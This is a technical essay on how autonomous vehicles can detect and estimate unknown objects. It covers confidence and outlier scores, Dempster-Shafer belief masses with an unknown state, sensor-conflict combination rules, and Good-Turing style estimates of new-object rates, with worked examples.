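The confidence scores failed in both directions. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects and have more than one valid label, so a network can reasonably assign low confidence to any one of them. Like the woman with the bicycle, these images belong to the known classes. When Li, Lu and colleagues compared them with photographs from unknown classes, the confidence scores reached an AUROC of only about 0.6.

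Networks also often gave high confidence to images from unknown classes. A small network that had learned only cars and trucks labelled many dogs "truck", with the same range of confidence as for real trucks. Larger ImageNet networks were as confident about striped textures as about images from their own classes, and detecting the textures as unknown was about as accurate as guessing.

The researchers set the threshold so that 95% of known images passed. When the score was the highest softmax probability, an average of 66.5% of unknown images also passed, across 14 networks and three collections of unknown images. The largest network did better, but it still let through 45% to 56% of the hardest collection, depending on which confidence-based score was used. These figures come from single photographs and do not carry over to a vehicle that also has video and lidar, but the cause of the errors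 is present in any classifier that has learned only to separate its known classes.

### Two scores and two thresholds

A system that rejects doubtful labels usually has one score and one threshold. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, propose two of each. An outlier score first determines whether the system accepts the input as belonging to the known classes. If it does, a confidence score determines whether the system trusts the label. Applied to the running example, the combinations are:

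| Object | Outlier score | Confidence in label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in plain view | passes | passes | label accepted |
| Woman pushing a bicycle | passes | fails | doubt between known labels |
| Kangaroo with unusual features | fails | not needed | possible unknown object |
| Kangaroo with pedestrian-like features | passes | passes | false label accepted |

The last row is the dog among the cats. A second threshold can't catch an object that looks familiar by both scores.

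A training method can also improve one of the two scores while worsening the other. Li, Sha and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with the standard cross-entropy loss, which penalises low probability for the correct label. They trained another with CutMix, which pastes a patch from one training image into another and mixes their labels accordingly. The CutMix network was slightly more accurate (77.8% against 77.3%) and better at separating the photographs from handwritten digits, which served as unknown objects. But its confidence was a worse guide to which of its labels were correct.

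The researchers compared the networks on both tasks using an F1 score, which combines the share of accepted labels that are correct with the share of known objects that the system accepts and labels correctly. A perfect score is 100. Cross-entropy led in the test with handwritten digits. It also led on larger sets of unknown images, by 67.4 to 66.0 on "near" sets, which resemble the training images, and by 57.1 to 55.9 on "far" sets, which differ more obviously. But this ranking depends on the outlier score used. With an outlier score based on the nearest training images, CutMix led on the far sets by 59.8 to 58.3.

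The second score helped mainly with far images. On CIFAR-100, confidence alone reached an F1 of 67.4 on the near sets and 57.0 on the far sets. Adding the most helpful outlier score for each group raised F1 to 67.7 and 59.2. A kangaroo photographed on the same roads as the pedestrians is closer to the near case, where the gain was only about a quarter of a point.

These F1 scores are also optimistic, because the researchers chose the thresholds that worked best on the test images. Two thresholds can never do worse than one under this procedure, since a threshold that doesn't help can be set to exclude nothing. In a stricter trial, Li, Sha and colleagues fixed the thresholds using one kind of unknown image and tested them on another. The two-score system reached 26.0, against 24.9 for the better single score. With thresholds chosen on the test images, it would have reached 31.9. Not knowing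 in advance what the unknown objects would look like therefore lowered the score by almost six points, while adding the second score raised it by about one.

### Outlier detection and failure detection

Failure detection means finding a classifier's wrong labels, whatever their cause. Studies from 2022 and 2023 found that a better outlier detector is not necessarily better at failure detection.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues tested many scores on known classes, corrupted images and new classes in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022). They measured the error rate among accepted labels, averaged over all levels of strictness. For one type of network on CIFAR-100, replacing softmax confidence with the Mahalanobis distance reduced this rate from 23.8% to 21.9% when the test included new classes from a similar dataset. On ordinary test images of known classes,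 the same change raised the rate from 1.4% to 2.1%. Across the study, outlier methods did best mainly when the new classes were very different from the known ones, and no method from the literature beat softmax confidence over the whole range of tests.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *OpenMix*, found a similar conflict in training. Outlier exposure trains a network to spread its probabilities evenly over the known labels when it sees unrelated images. This improves the detection of unknown classes. But in one of their networks, at a threshold that accepted 95% of correct labels, it increased the share of misclassified images that were also accepted from 30% to 39%. Zhu and colleagues explain that the method compresses each known class into a tight region of the feature space and lowers confidence in correct labels, which makes correct and incorrect labels harder to separate. Their method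 assigns the unrelated images to an extra class and mixes them with training images, and it improved the detection of both unknown classes and misclassified images.

Shin and Kim (2026) also find that the tasks differ, but with some useful overlap. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, they report that feature-based outlier detectors consistently do worse than softmax confidence at predicting misclassifications. They argue that these detectors mostly measure how well the classes separate, which the confidence already reflects. Shin and Kim removed the main directions of variation from the features and measured how far the remainder lay from that of correctly labelled training images of the predicted class. Using this distance alongside confidence matched or improved failure detection in 382 of 385 combinations of network and image change. Some gains were small, such as 0.08 and 0.42 percentage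 points of AUROC for two versions of the same network.

### The case for one score

A vehicle about to act on a false label needs to be careful, whether the object is a pedestrian it has misclassified or a kangaroo it has no class for. Jaeger and colleagues therefore want researchers to judge a score by whether it catches the classifier's wrong labels. They object to the usual outlier tests, which reward a detector for accepting an image from the known distribution even if the classifier mislabels it. Zhu and colleagues also hold that a system should reject misclassified known objects and unknown objects together. A single score for both is also simpler to test and gives engineers only one threshold to set.

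*Position* offers a formula for such a score. It multiplies the probability of the input by the probability of the label given that input:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x)

Here x is the input and y is the label. An unfamiliar input lowers p(x), and doubt between known labels lowers p(y | x), so either can lower the product p(x)p(y | x). In an experiment that used the true input probabilities, which no working system has, this product ranked doubtful images better than softmax confidence alone.

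The drawback, which *Position* acknowledges, is that the product alone doesn't show whether the doubt comes from the input or from the label. If, on a scale from 0 to 1, a kangaroo scores 0.5 for familiarity and 0.98 for its label, while the woman with the bicycle scores 0.98 and 0.5, both products are 0.49.

The distinction may not matter much for an immediate decision to slow down. It matters more for the vehicle's next move, because a system unsure whether something is a pedestrian or a cyclist can allow for two familiar patterns of motion, while an unknown object may follow neither. It matters most to the engineers, who would need more images of cyclists to correct a misclassification but a new class to cover an unknown object. A system can use the combined score to trigger caution and record both parts for later analysis. That seems better than choosing between them, provided nobody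 takes a high outlier score as proof of a missing class.

### Unusual members of known classes

A person in a wheelchair or a dinosaur costume is still a pedestrian if the designers' definition includes every person who is not in or on a vehicle, so a correct label exists even if the training images contain nobody like this. Jaeger and colleagues give examples for a classifier of apes and bears. An ape of a breed missing from the training data still belongs to a known class, whereas a meerkat belongs to a new class in a similar setting, and a house number to a new class in a completely different one.

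Outlier scores can do badly on the unfamiliar ape, because it differs from the training images even when the classifier labels it correctly. Jaeger and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 by training on broad classes with one subclass missing from each, then adding the missing subclasses to the test set. The average error rate among accepted labels was 7.0% with softmax confidence and 15.8% with the Mahalanobis distance. More training data would help if it included the missing subgroup, but more images of people walking upright may do little to help a classifier recognise the person in the wheelchair.

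A one-dimensional example from Li, Lu and colleagues shows why a rare reading doesn't necessarily indicate an unknown object. A measurement averages 0 for known objects and 2 for unknown ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. Readings of −2 and 2 are equally rare among known objects, so a detector that uses only rarity treats them alike. But a reading of 2 is about 7 times as likely for an unknown object as for a known one, while a reading of −2 is about 400 times as likely for a known object. A detector can't learn these ratios from known objects alone, because they also depend on the readings that unknown objects produce.

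### Classes with disputed boundaries

For some objects, people disagree about whether a known label applies. An electric scooter rider might count as a pedestrian, as a cyclist or as neither, and no image of the rider will settle it. Li, Lu and colleagues write that what counts as out-of-distribution is ultimately up to the user. They imagine a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model of how common each breed is would typically rate any dog as 100 times more of an outlier than any cat, which is useless to someone looking for animals that are neither.

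The designers therefore have to write down where each class ends before anyone counts errors. On the earlier road, one object in ten is unknown, and one in five of those is a scooter rider whom the classifier labels "pedestrian". If the designers extend "pedestrian" to include scooter riders, the unknown share falls from 10% to 8%, and 2% of all objects change from errors to correct labels, even though the classifier is the same and the vehicle still predicts that the rider will move at walking speed. A definition based on how road users move would keep scooter riders separate from pedestrians.

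## Separating missing classes from poorly known performance with belief masses

Even when every class is clearly defined, designers may lack the data to say how a classifier treats the objects in each class. In Gansch and Adee's table for cars and pedestrians, the "car/pedestrian" column held the probability that the analysts could not divide between the two labels. Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster proposed in 1967 and Glenn Shafer developed in 1976, is a general method for calculating with such undivided probability. In his thesis, Adee uses it to distinguish poor knowledge of a system's performance from the possibility that the model lacks a class.

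### Weight on sets of possibilities

The theory starts from a frame of discernment, Ω, a list of mutually exclusive possibilities. A mass function m distributes a total weight of 1 over the subsets of Ω. Weight on a subset supports the subset as a whole, without specifying how that weight is divided among its members.

Suppose the frame is {car, pedestrian}, and the evidence from a camera amounts to m({car}) = 0.5, m({pedestrian}) = 0.2 and m({car, pedestrian}) = 0.3. With ordinary probabilities, someone would have to divide the last 0.3, perhaps into halves for want of a better idea. Dempster-Shafer theory leaves it whole and gives every set A a lower and an upper limit, called belief and plausibility:

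Bel(A) = sum of m(B) over all non-empty sets B that lie inside A

Pl(A) = sum of m(B) over all sets B that share at least one member with A

The belief in A is the total weight that already supports A. The plausibility of A also includes the weight that could still support it. For the car, the belief is 0.5 and the plausibility is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.

### What a closed frame leaves out

Shafer's version of the theory assumes that the frame is complete and allows no mass on the empty set. If the frame is {car, pedestrian}, an engineer who knows nothing about an object puts all the mass on that whole set. Each label then has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1, which is as much ignorance as the frame allows. But the belief in "car or pedestrian" is 1, so this assignment still implies certainty that the object is one of the two, and no set is available for the suspicion that it is something else,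 such as a kangaroo.

A label called "unknown" does not necessarily fill this gap. *Sensor Data Fusion in Top-View Grid Maps using Evidential Reasoning* (2022) describes a map of a vehicle's surroundings in which "unknown object type" means the set of car, two-wheeler, pedestrian, other mobile object and immobile object. Mass on this set means that the sensor data do not establish which of the five is present. The map can represent the kangaroo only because its designers included "other mobile object" as a residual class.

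### Three plausibilities

Adee adds a state u to the frame, for everything that the designers may have failed to consider. The frame for cars and pedestrians becomes {car, pedestrian, u}. Adee exempts the single known states from uncertainty and sorts the other non-empty sets into three groups:

- E, epistemic: sets of two or more known states, here only {car, pedestrian}.
- O, ontological: the set {u} alone.
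- EO, mixed: sets that contain u and at least one known state, here {car, u}, {pedestrian, u} and {car, pedestrian, u}.

Each group has its own plausibility. For a single state B, the calculation starts with the belief in B and adds the mass of those sets in the group that contain B:

Pl_E(B) = Bel(B) + mass of the sets in E that contain B

Pl_O(B) = Bel(B) + mass of the sets in O that contain B

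Pl_EO(B) = Bel(B) + mass of the sets in EO that contain B

An extended evidential network is a Bayesian network that uses belief masses instead of probabilities and reports these measures for its final node. Separating missing classes from poorly known performance should help engineers decide whether to extend the model or refine it, and a large mixed part may call for both.

Adee's example is a lidar system that detects only cars. Reflections and occlusion affect the lidar's performance, which in turn affects detection. Experts supplied the tables, and the network gives these masses for the detection result:

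| Set | Mass | Group |
|---|---|---|
| {detect} | 0.400 | single known state |
| {no detect} | 0.116 | single known state |
| {unknown} | 0.116 | O |
| {detect, no detect} | 0.168 | E |
| {detect, no detect, unknown} | 0.200 | EO |

The belief in "detect" is 0.400. The plausibilities follow by addition:

Pl_E(detect) = 0.400 + 0.168 = 0.568

Pl_O(detect) = 0.400 + 0 = 0.400

Pl_EO(detect) = 0.400 + 0.200 = 0.600

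The ordinary plausibility counts both additions and comes to 0.768.

The epistemic part works as Adee intends. The gap between belief and epistemic plausibility is 0.10 when the lidar performs well (0.50 and 0.60) and 0.20 when it performs badly (0.30 and 0.50). Adee attributes the wider gap to the experts' poorer knowledge of detection under bad conditions and suggests gathering better evidence about detection in those conditions.

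### A measure that cannot move

The second sum is zero whatever the experts believe, because the only member of {u} is not a known state. Ontological plausibility therefore equals belief for every known state. If the experts moved the 0.168 from {detect, no detect} to {unknown}, the mass on the unknown state would rise to 0.284, but Pl_O(detect) would still be 0.400. In Adee's results, the two measures have identical values overall, at low performance and at high performance. Because the gap between them is zero in any model, it cannot be used to measure ontological uncertainty.

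Applying the formula to u itself would not solve the problem, because it would count the same 0.116 twice. Adee also restricts the method to the original states.

For a known state, the mixed measure shows how much weight could still go either to that state or to something missing from the model. In the lidar example, all of this weight lies on the full frame, so it reflects general uncertainty, and it is 0.20 at both low and high performance. Mass on a smaller set such as {car, u} would be more useful. It could come from a radar that rules out a pedestrian but cannot distinguish a car from a motorised tricycle, which is outside the known classes.

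For the missing class itself, it is simplest to use the ordinary limits for u, which are a belief of 0.116 and a plausibility of 0.116 + 0.200 = 0.316. Together with the epistemic gap for each known state, these two numbers separate missing classes from poorly known performance, as the three plausibilities were designed to do.

It is less clear what the 0.116 refers to. A car is either detected or not, so a third outcome is hard to picture, and Adee suggests that the mass may represent the experts' belief about how the system was developed. On a frame of true objects, the mass would be the weight given to objects outside the taxonomy, but it would still be an expert's guess.

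### Mass on the empty set

A different approach keeps the frame unchanged and drops the rule that the empty set must have no mass. *The Nature of the Unnormalized Beliefs Encountered in the Transferable Belief Model* (Smets, 2013; first published in 1992) explains that the empty set can receive mass for two reasons. The evidence may be contradictory, as when one witness places the answer inside a set and another places it outside. The frame may also be incomplete, because people can list only the possibilities they can conceive of, and support for an unlisted one can only go to the empty set.

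Other versions of the theory redistribute this mass among the remaining possibilities. Smets objects that this hides the conflict, and he also gives a mathematical argument against it. If a random device selects one of two belief functions and new information then excludes some possibilities, averaging the two functions and then updating should give the same result as updating each and then averaging. Smets proves that this holds only if the mass that supported the excluded possibilities is not redistributed.

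### Two sensors that disagree

The choice matters when a vehicle combines data from its sensors. For example, a vehicle using the frame {car, pedestrian, u} might encounter a rider on an electric scooter. The camera detects an upright person and assigns a mass of 0.80 to pedestrian and 0.20 to the whole frame. The radar measures a speed too high for walking and assigns 0.75 to car and 0.25 to the whole frame.

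To combine them, the system multiplies each camera mass by each radar mass and assigns the product to whatever the two sets have in common. This assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent. Pedestrian receives 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20, car receives 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15, and the whole frame receives 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. The remaining product, 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60, belongs to pedestrian and car, which have nothing in common. The rules differ in where they put this 0.60:

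| Rule | Pedestrian | Car | Whole frame | Empty set | Belief and plausibility of u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 and 0.125 |
| Yager | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 and 0.65 |
| Smets | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0 and 0.05 |

Dempster's rule discards the conflict of 0.60 and divides the other masses by 0.40 so that they sum to 1. Nothing in the result shows that the sensors disagreed. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance and adds it to the mass on the whole frame, which rises to 0.65. This makes an unknown object plausible without giving it any belief. It works only if the frame contains u, because with the frame {car, pedestrian} the same 0.65 would mean "car or pedestrian". Dubois and Prade's rule would put the 0.60 on {car, pedestrian} even with u in the frame, in effect assuming that one of the two sensors is right.

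Smets's rule keeps the conflict in its result. If the frame did not contain u, someone could read the 0.60 as support for an object outside the frame, and in this case they would be right.

### When conflict points to an unknown object

*A Relationship of Conflicting Belief Masses to Open World Assumption* (Daniel, 2016) gives a simple case in which that reading fails. Two people agree that a six-sided die is fair, so each puts 1/6 on every face. Combining their masses leaves 1/36 on each face and 5/6 on the empty set, but this does not mean that the die is likely to land on an edge. Adding a third person with the same opinion would raise the mass on the empty set to 35/36.

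Daniel shows that the empty-set mass measures support for something unlisted only if every set with mass includes it. In the scooter example, the camera's 0.80 would have to mean "not a car", which is the set {pedestrian, u}, and the radar's 0.75 would have to mean "not a pedestrian", which is {car, u}. These sets share only u, so the 0.60 becomes belief in an unknown object and no conflict remains. But belief in "car or pedestrian" is then 0, and would stay 0 however clear the sensor readings were. Daniel therefore recommends adding an explicit element for the unexpected, as Adee does, and leaving the empty set to represent conflict.

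Whether the object counts as unknown thus depends on what we take a sensor's output to rule out. *Open World Dempster-Shafer Theory/The Transferable Belief Model with Intervals* (Skau, Bowers and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a weather forecast adapted from a puzzle by Lotfi Zadeh. One forecaster expects rain and another expects snow, and both allow a small chance of hail. Under Dempster's rule, hail becomes certain. If the forecasters instead state what they rule out, 0.99 of the mass goes to some kind of precipitation that neither had considered. Stating what is ruled out may often describe a camera's output more accurately, since a classifier can learn to separate pedestrians from cars without learning what makes something a pedestrian.

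Skau, Armstrong and colleagues (2023) tested negative evidence on measurements of iris flowers in *Open World Dempster-Shafer Using Complementary Sets*. They trained a separate classifier for each species, which could output only "this species" or "not this species", and combined the classifiers for Versicolor and Virginica. Of 20 Versicolor flowers, 15 got the right label, one got the wrong label, two got both labels and two got neither. All 20 flowers of a third species, Setosa, got neither label. The method recorded "both" as conflict and "neither" as a possible missing class, whereas Smets's rule would have put both outcomes on the empty set. When the researchers added a Setosa classifier, all 20 Setosa flowers moved to the new class, and the earlier masses needed no recalculation.

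A "neither" result still did not prove that a class was missing. Of the 23 flowers with this result, two Versicolor and one Virginica belonged to species that the classifiers were supposed to recognise. The other 20 were Setosa.

In driving, ordinary changes in the scene also cause conflict. *Map-aided Fusion Using Evidential Grids for Mobile Perception in Urban Environment* (2012) compares a stored map with each new scan and treats a conflict about whether a cell is free as a sign that something has appeared or disappeared. According to *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule* (2026), other researchers have used such conflict to detect moving objects. A pedestrian stepping into an empty space would cause it as readily as an object outside the known classes, such as a kangaroo.

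Müller and Buchholz (2021), in *Subjective logic reasoning*, use conflict as an alarm for unreliable sources, for example when a car at a junction with a blocked view receives data from sensors elsewhere. Their measure first converts each source's masses into probabilities by dividing the uncommitted mass according to prior probabilities. It then multiplies half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sources' probabilities by the share of mass each source has committed. With equal priors for car and pedestrian, the camera gives the scooter rider a 0.90 probability of being a pedestrian and the radar gives 0.125, so the degree of conflict is 0.775 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.47. For the two people with the die it is 0, so the measure avoids Daniel's false alarm. But a faulty radar could also produce a conflict of 0.47.

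Conflict between the sensors, like the answer "none" in the Bayesian network, is evidence of an unknown object only to the extent that unknown objects cause it more often than known ones do. Even then, most conflicts come from known objects if unknown objects are rare enough. Agreement doesn't rule out an unknown object either, because a kangaroo that resembles a pedestrian in both sensors' data causes no conflict.

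### A class that only one source knows

He, Ma and colleagues (2025) prove in *FNBT* that Dempster's rule can permanently exclude a possible class when one classifier lacks a class that another has. Suppose a new classifier assigns a mass of 0.9 to scooter and 0.1 to pedestrian, while an old one, which has no scooter class, assigns 0.6 to pedestrian and 0.4 to car. Pedestrian is the only class they share, so Dempster's rule scales its product of 0.06 up to 1. The scooter's plausibility is then 0, and no later evidence combined by the same rule can raise it.

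He and colleagues avoid this by extending the frame to all three classes and restating each mass as evidence against the alternatives. "Scooter" from the new classifier becomes "not a pedestrian", because pedestrian was the only alternative it gave any weight. "Pedestrian" from the old classifier becomes "not a car". After the other two masses are restated in the same way, Dempster's rule gives scooter a belief of 0.54 and a plausibility of 0.90, while pedestrian falls to 0.06. The method works here because one classifier already had a scooter class. The extended frame contains only classes that at least one source supports, so it would still lack a class for kangaroos.

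### A lidar study without an unknown state

Patel and Jung (2025), in *Uncertainty Representation in a SOTIF-Related Use Case with Dempster-Shafer Theory*, apply the theory to a simulated vehicle with lidar that is about to overtake a cyclist in rain and fog while a truck approaches. Their frame has four outcomes: a detected cyclist, a detected truck, a missed object, and a detection with no object present. They cite the extended evidential network but classify their own sources of uncertainty only as aleatory or epistemic, and their frame has no u. A deer that the system labels "cyclist" fits none of the four outcomes properly, because the system has detected a real object that is not a cyclist.

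They combine the evidence with Yager's rule and rank the sources of uncertainty by the gap between plausibility and belief. A gap of 0.5 or more counts as high impact. Rain intensity, lidar performance and surface type reach this level, while scattering of the lidar signal ranks low. A second analysis measures how much belief and plausibility vary between conditions, and there scattering and rain rank highest. The rankings can differ because a source can have a narrow gap in each condition and still shift the results a great deal from one condition to the next.

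Without u, Yager's rule must assign all conflict to the known outcomes. On the frame {car, pedestrian}, "pedestrian" would have a belief of 0.20 and a plausibility of 0.85 for the scooter rider. By Patel and Jung's threshold, that gap of 0.65 would count as high uncertainty about detecting pedestrians, and engineers would look for its cause in the sensors or the weather. Patel and Jung propose algorithms that adapt to the weather, noise reduction, and simulated training data for extreme weather. These remedies are reasonable for a cyclist in fog, but none would add a missing class. Patel and Jung caution that their conclusions depend on subjective masses and on the choice of combination rule.

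## Estimating how often unknown objects will appear

An unknown state needs a numerical value in both Bayesian networks and belief-mass models. Gansch and Adee use 0.1 only as an illustration, and experts supplied the 0.116 in the lidar example. Adee argues in his thesis that such values can only come from expert guesses. He says an analyst may add a figure for ontological uncertainty to results learned from data, but no algorithm can supply one, because anything an algorithm quantifies is epistemic by definition.

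### Guessing and counting

The last step of Adee's argument follows from the definitions, because an algorithm can estimate only quantities that the model already contains. But an expert who writes 0.1 into the table also adds a quantity to the model, and doubt about whether it should be 0.1 or 0.02 is just as epistemic. The argument is therefore about what to call the number, and is not a reason to prefer an expert's guess to a count.

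We can estimate how often unknown kinds of object will appear even though nobody can calculate what they are. Ecologists have long done the same for animals. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) cites an estimate of 8.7 million species on Earth, of which biologists have discovered 14%. A rate obtained by counting has an advantage over a guess because further observation can show it to be wrong.

Suppose a log contains 10,000 objects from representative drives. The taxonomy covers only cars, cyclists and pedestrians, but the labellers name every object in their own words. These three classes account for 9,700 objects. The other 300 belong to 35 other kinds, such as deer and mattresses, and 12 of these kinds appear only once.

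The share of objects outside the taxonomy is 300 / 10,000 = 0.03, which is a reasonable probability for the unknown state as long as the taxonomy keeps its three classes. If the designers add all 35 kinds, the unknown state covers only kinds that never appeared in the log, and the same division gives zero. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains that observed frequencies assign all the probability to things already seen, leaving out the "missing probability mass" of everything else. Estimating that mass requires a different method.

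### Kinds seen only once

I. J. Good published the standard estimate in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. If f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n the number of objects, then:

P(next object is of a new kind) ≈ f₁ / n = 12 / 10,000 = 0.0012

The method works because an object removed from the log at random can stand in for the next one on the road. Its kind is missing from the other 9,999 objects only if it was the sole example, which is true of 12 objects in 10,000. Because the method predicts from 9,999 objects rather than 10,000, its estimate is slightly too high on average, by at most 1/n, or 0.0001 here.

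The Good-Turing estimate assumes that objects are drawn independently from a mixture that stays the same, but it requires no assumption about how many kinds exist or how common each one is. The estimate is noisy, because another set of drives could easily have produced 8 or 16 single sightings instead of 12.

### The Chinese restaurant process

A second method assumes a pattern for the whole collection of kinds. Customers enter an imaginary restaurant one by one. Each joins an occupied table with a probability proportional to the number of people already there, or opens a new table. Customers correspond to objects and tables to kinds. After n customers, the probability of a new table is:

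α / (n + α) = 5 / 10,005 ≈ 0.0005

The parameter α controls how readily new kinds appear. A team might choose α = 5 because it produces about 38 kinds in 10,000 objects, which matches the 3 + 35 = 38 kinds in the log. Under this process, the rate at which new kinds appear roughly halves each time the log doubles, but never reaches zero.

### When nothing new turns up

Suppose the team now freezes its list of 38 kinds and records a fresh 10,000 objects, all of which are on the list. If the true rate of unlisted objects is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^10,000. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003, so the team can state with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is about 3/n when all n objects are on the list. The rule gives an upper limit but no best estimate. Like the Good-Turing estimate,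 it assumes that the objects are independent and come from an unchanging mixture.

### Why the answers differ

Good-Turing and the restaurant process use different features of the same log. With α = 5, the process predicts about five kinds seen once. The log has 12, which the process would produce in fewer than one log in a hundred. Setting α to 12 would fit the single sightings and reproduce the 0.0012, but would predict about 81 kinds in total. The imagined road has more rare kinds than the process allows for. An extended process with a second parameter can represent such roads, but Good-Turing seems the better choice for a safety estimate here, since it doesn't depend on the road following the process's pattern.

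The 0.0003 figure comes from different data and fits badly with both other figures. If the rate were 0.0012, the probability of finding no new kind in a fresh log of 10,000 objects would be about 6 in a million. Under the restaurant process, it would be about 3%. A team that got all three results would have reason to suspect that something changed between the logs. Perhaps the second set of drives used quieter streets, or the labellers had received the list of 38 kinds and stopped inventing names.

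### What spoils the count

None of these methods can predict changes in what appears on the streets. A log from the year before shared electric scooters arrived would have given a low rate of new kinds of object, which was accurate for that year but no help in predicting the next. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2025) warns that any continuing change in the operating environment, and every software update, can invalidate earlier driving experience. Burton and Herd's view that ontological uncertainty cannot be reliably quantified is strongest here.

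Sightings also come in clusters. A camera records the same mattress in dozens of frames, so a team that counts frames may find no kind with a single sighting and get a Good-Turing estimate of zero. Counting each physical object once corrects this, but a carnival procession can still add a dozen new kinds in ten minutes. Clustering affects the rule of three too. If the 10,000 fresh objects came from 100 drives, and the objects within each drive were much alike, it is safer to apply the rule to the 100 drives, which means that up to 3% of drives could include a new kind.

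A rate estimated from the log can be too low if the detector misses objects of new kinds. If it misses three in four, the true rate could be about four times the estimate. Engineers can check a sample of raw recordings for missed objects, but objects that no sensor registered will be missing from both the recordings and the log.

Labellers can distort the estimate as much as sensors can. If they file nine of the 12 single sightings under "pedestrian" or "cyclist", the estimate drops from 0.0012 to 0.0003 and the log looks more complete. A misspelt name raises the estimate, because it creates a separate kind with one member.

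### How finely to divide the world

The estimate depends on what counts as a kind. If the labellers replace "dog" with the names of breeds, and nine breeds appear once each, the single sightings rise from 12 to 21 and the estimate from 0.0012 to 0.0021, even though the objects on the road are the same. Each estimate is correct for its own level of detail, so the team has to fix that level before counting, just as it has to fix the boundaries of the known classes.

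Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, tested this effect on wearable motion-sensor data. They took 1,533 five-second recordings of people performing 14 activities, then subdivided the activities by sensor tilt and movement intensity. The number of observed states rose from 14 to 44 to 78, and the share of recordings in states with few examples rose with it. On another set of wearable data, a still finer division left about 95% of recordings in states with fewer than five examples. They found the same percentage for the main diagnoses in 275 hospital admissions.

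It is doubtful that the match reflects a general property of deployed systems, as Pal and colleagues suggest, because finer divisions can push the percentage towards 100. Their results also don't test Good-Turing. Pal and colleagues present its formula for entirely unseen states, but calculate their figures from observed frequencies, which give unseen states no weight.

The closest study in driving concerns traffic scenarios. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, used drone recordings of German motorways. A neural network grouped 9,841 training scenarios, each three seconds long, into 64, 128 or 253 categories. The researchers then added an imaginary new category and simulated how many scenarios a team would have to collect to be 95% certain of seeing every category, including the new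 one. The column for the rule of three is an addition:

| Frequency of the new category | Rule of three | 64 categories | 128 categories | 253 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,853 | 29,986 | 35,773 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 29,544 | 35,549 | 39,144 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 296,881 | 301,999 | 296,292 |

When the new category is rarer than all the known ones, the simulation adds little to the rule of three. The required number of scenarios jumps in the top row because the finer divisions probably contain known categories with a single scenario. Such a category has a frequency of 1 in 9,841, so seeing it at least once with 95% certainty takes about 29,500 scenarios. Roßberg and colleagues report that their result contradicts an earlier study with artificial data, which found that the number of categories made no difference. The two results are compatible if the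 known categories in the earlier study were all more common than the new one.

Their 9,841 scenarios meet only the smallest requirement in the table. The frequencies also differ from those on the road, because the researchers balanced the data to include roughly equal numbers of left lane changes, right lane changes and scenarios without a lane change. The network also assigns every scenario to the nearest existing category, so a new kind of scenario would go unnoticed, as it can with human labellers.

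### Species counts in software testing

Software testers have tried species estimation on a much larger scale. A fuzzer is a program that runs other software on many generated inputs to find faults. Böhme treats each input as an animal and each path through the software as a species. The Good-Turing method then estimates the probability that the next input will take a new path.

If no input has exposed a fault so far, the first input to expose one would count as a new species. The probability of a fault on the next input therefore can't exceed the probability of a new species, a bound that *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) also states. Böhme tested the estimates by fuzzing six security-critical programs for a combined 8.2 months. The estimates had fairly low bias and high precision, and they improved as inputs accumulated. This is encouraging because the fuzzer chose new inputs based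 on earlier ones, which broke the assumption of independent draws.

The bound applies only partly to driving. If a log contained no dangerous reactions to unlisted objects, the bound would limit the probability that the next object is of a new kind and provokes such a reaction. It would not cover dangers involving known kinds, such as a pedestrian hidden by low sun. Vehicles also encounter objects far more slowly than fuzzers generate inputs. Böhme imagines a client who wants the probability of finding a vulnerability to be below 1 in 100 million. Google's fuzzing service was generating about 10 trillion inputs a day, whereas a vehicle would have to drive 5 million kilometres to meet 100 million objects, assuming 20 objects per kilometre on a city street.

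### From sightings to harm

The same assumption turns a rate per object into a rate per distance:

0.0012 × 20 = 0.024 new kinds per km, or one every 42 km

With the restaurant estimate of 0.0005, the interval is 100 km. On a motorway with only two objects per kilometre, both intervals would be ten times as long.

Most of these encounters are harmless. Suppose one in 1,000 objects of a new kind lies in the vehicle's path, the vehicle reacts wrongly to one in five of those, and one in ten of the wrong reactions ends in a collision because nobody averts it. Collisions with objects of new kinds would then occur about once every 2 million km. The count of new kinds gives only the rate of encounters, so each of the other three factors needs its own evidence.

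ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a fault, has a similar chain. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, list its links: how often a triggering condition occurs, whether the surroundings allow harm, whether the people involved can avert it, and how severe it would be. In their example, a plate of ice on the roof of a lorry is the triggering condition, and the hazard is that the vehicle behind fails to increase its distance. Someone gets hurt only if the plate also comes loose at the wrong moment. Putze and colleagues complain that the standard never defines "hazardous behaviour", though several of its other terms depend on it, so forecasters should state which link they are counting.

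Another option is to weight rare states by their consequences. In an example from Pal and colleagues, forward falls make up 7.3% of the recordings and have a weight of 1, while climbing stairs makes up 8.0% and has a weight of 0.6. Falls therefore contribute 0.073 to the total and climbing stairs 0.048. This works for known activities with too few recordings, but a team can't set a weight for a kind of object that nobody has seen, except perhaps from general features such as the size of earlier objects that were each seen only once.

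### The heavy tail

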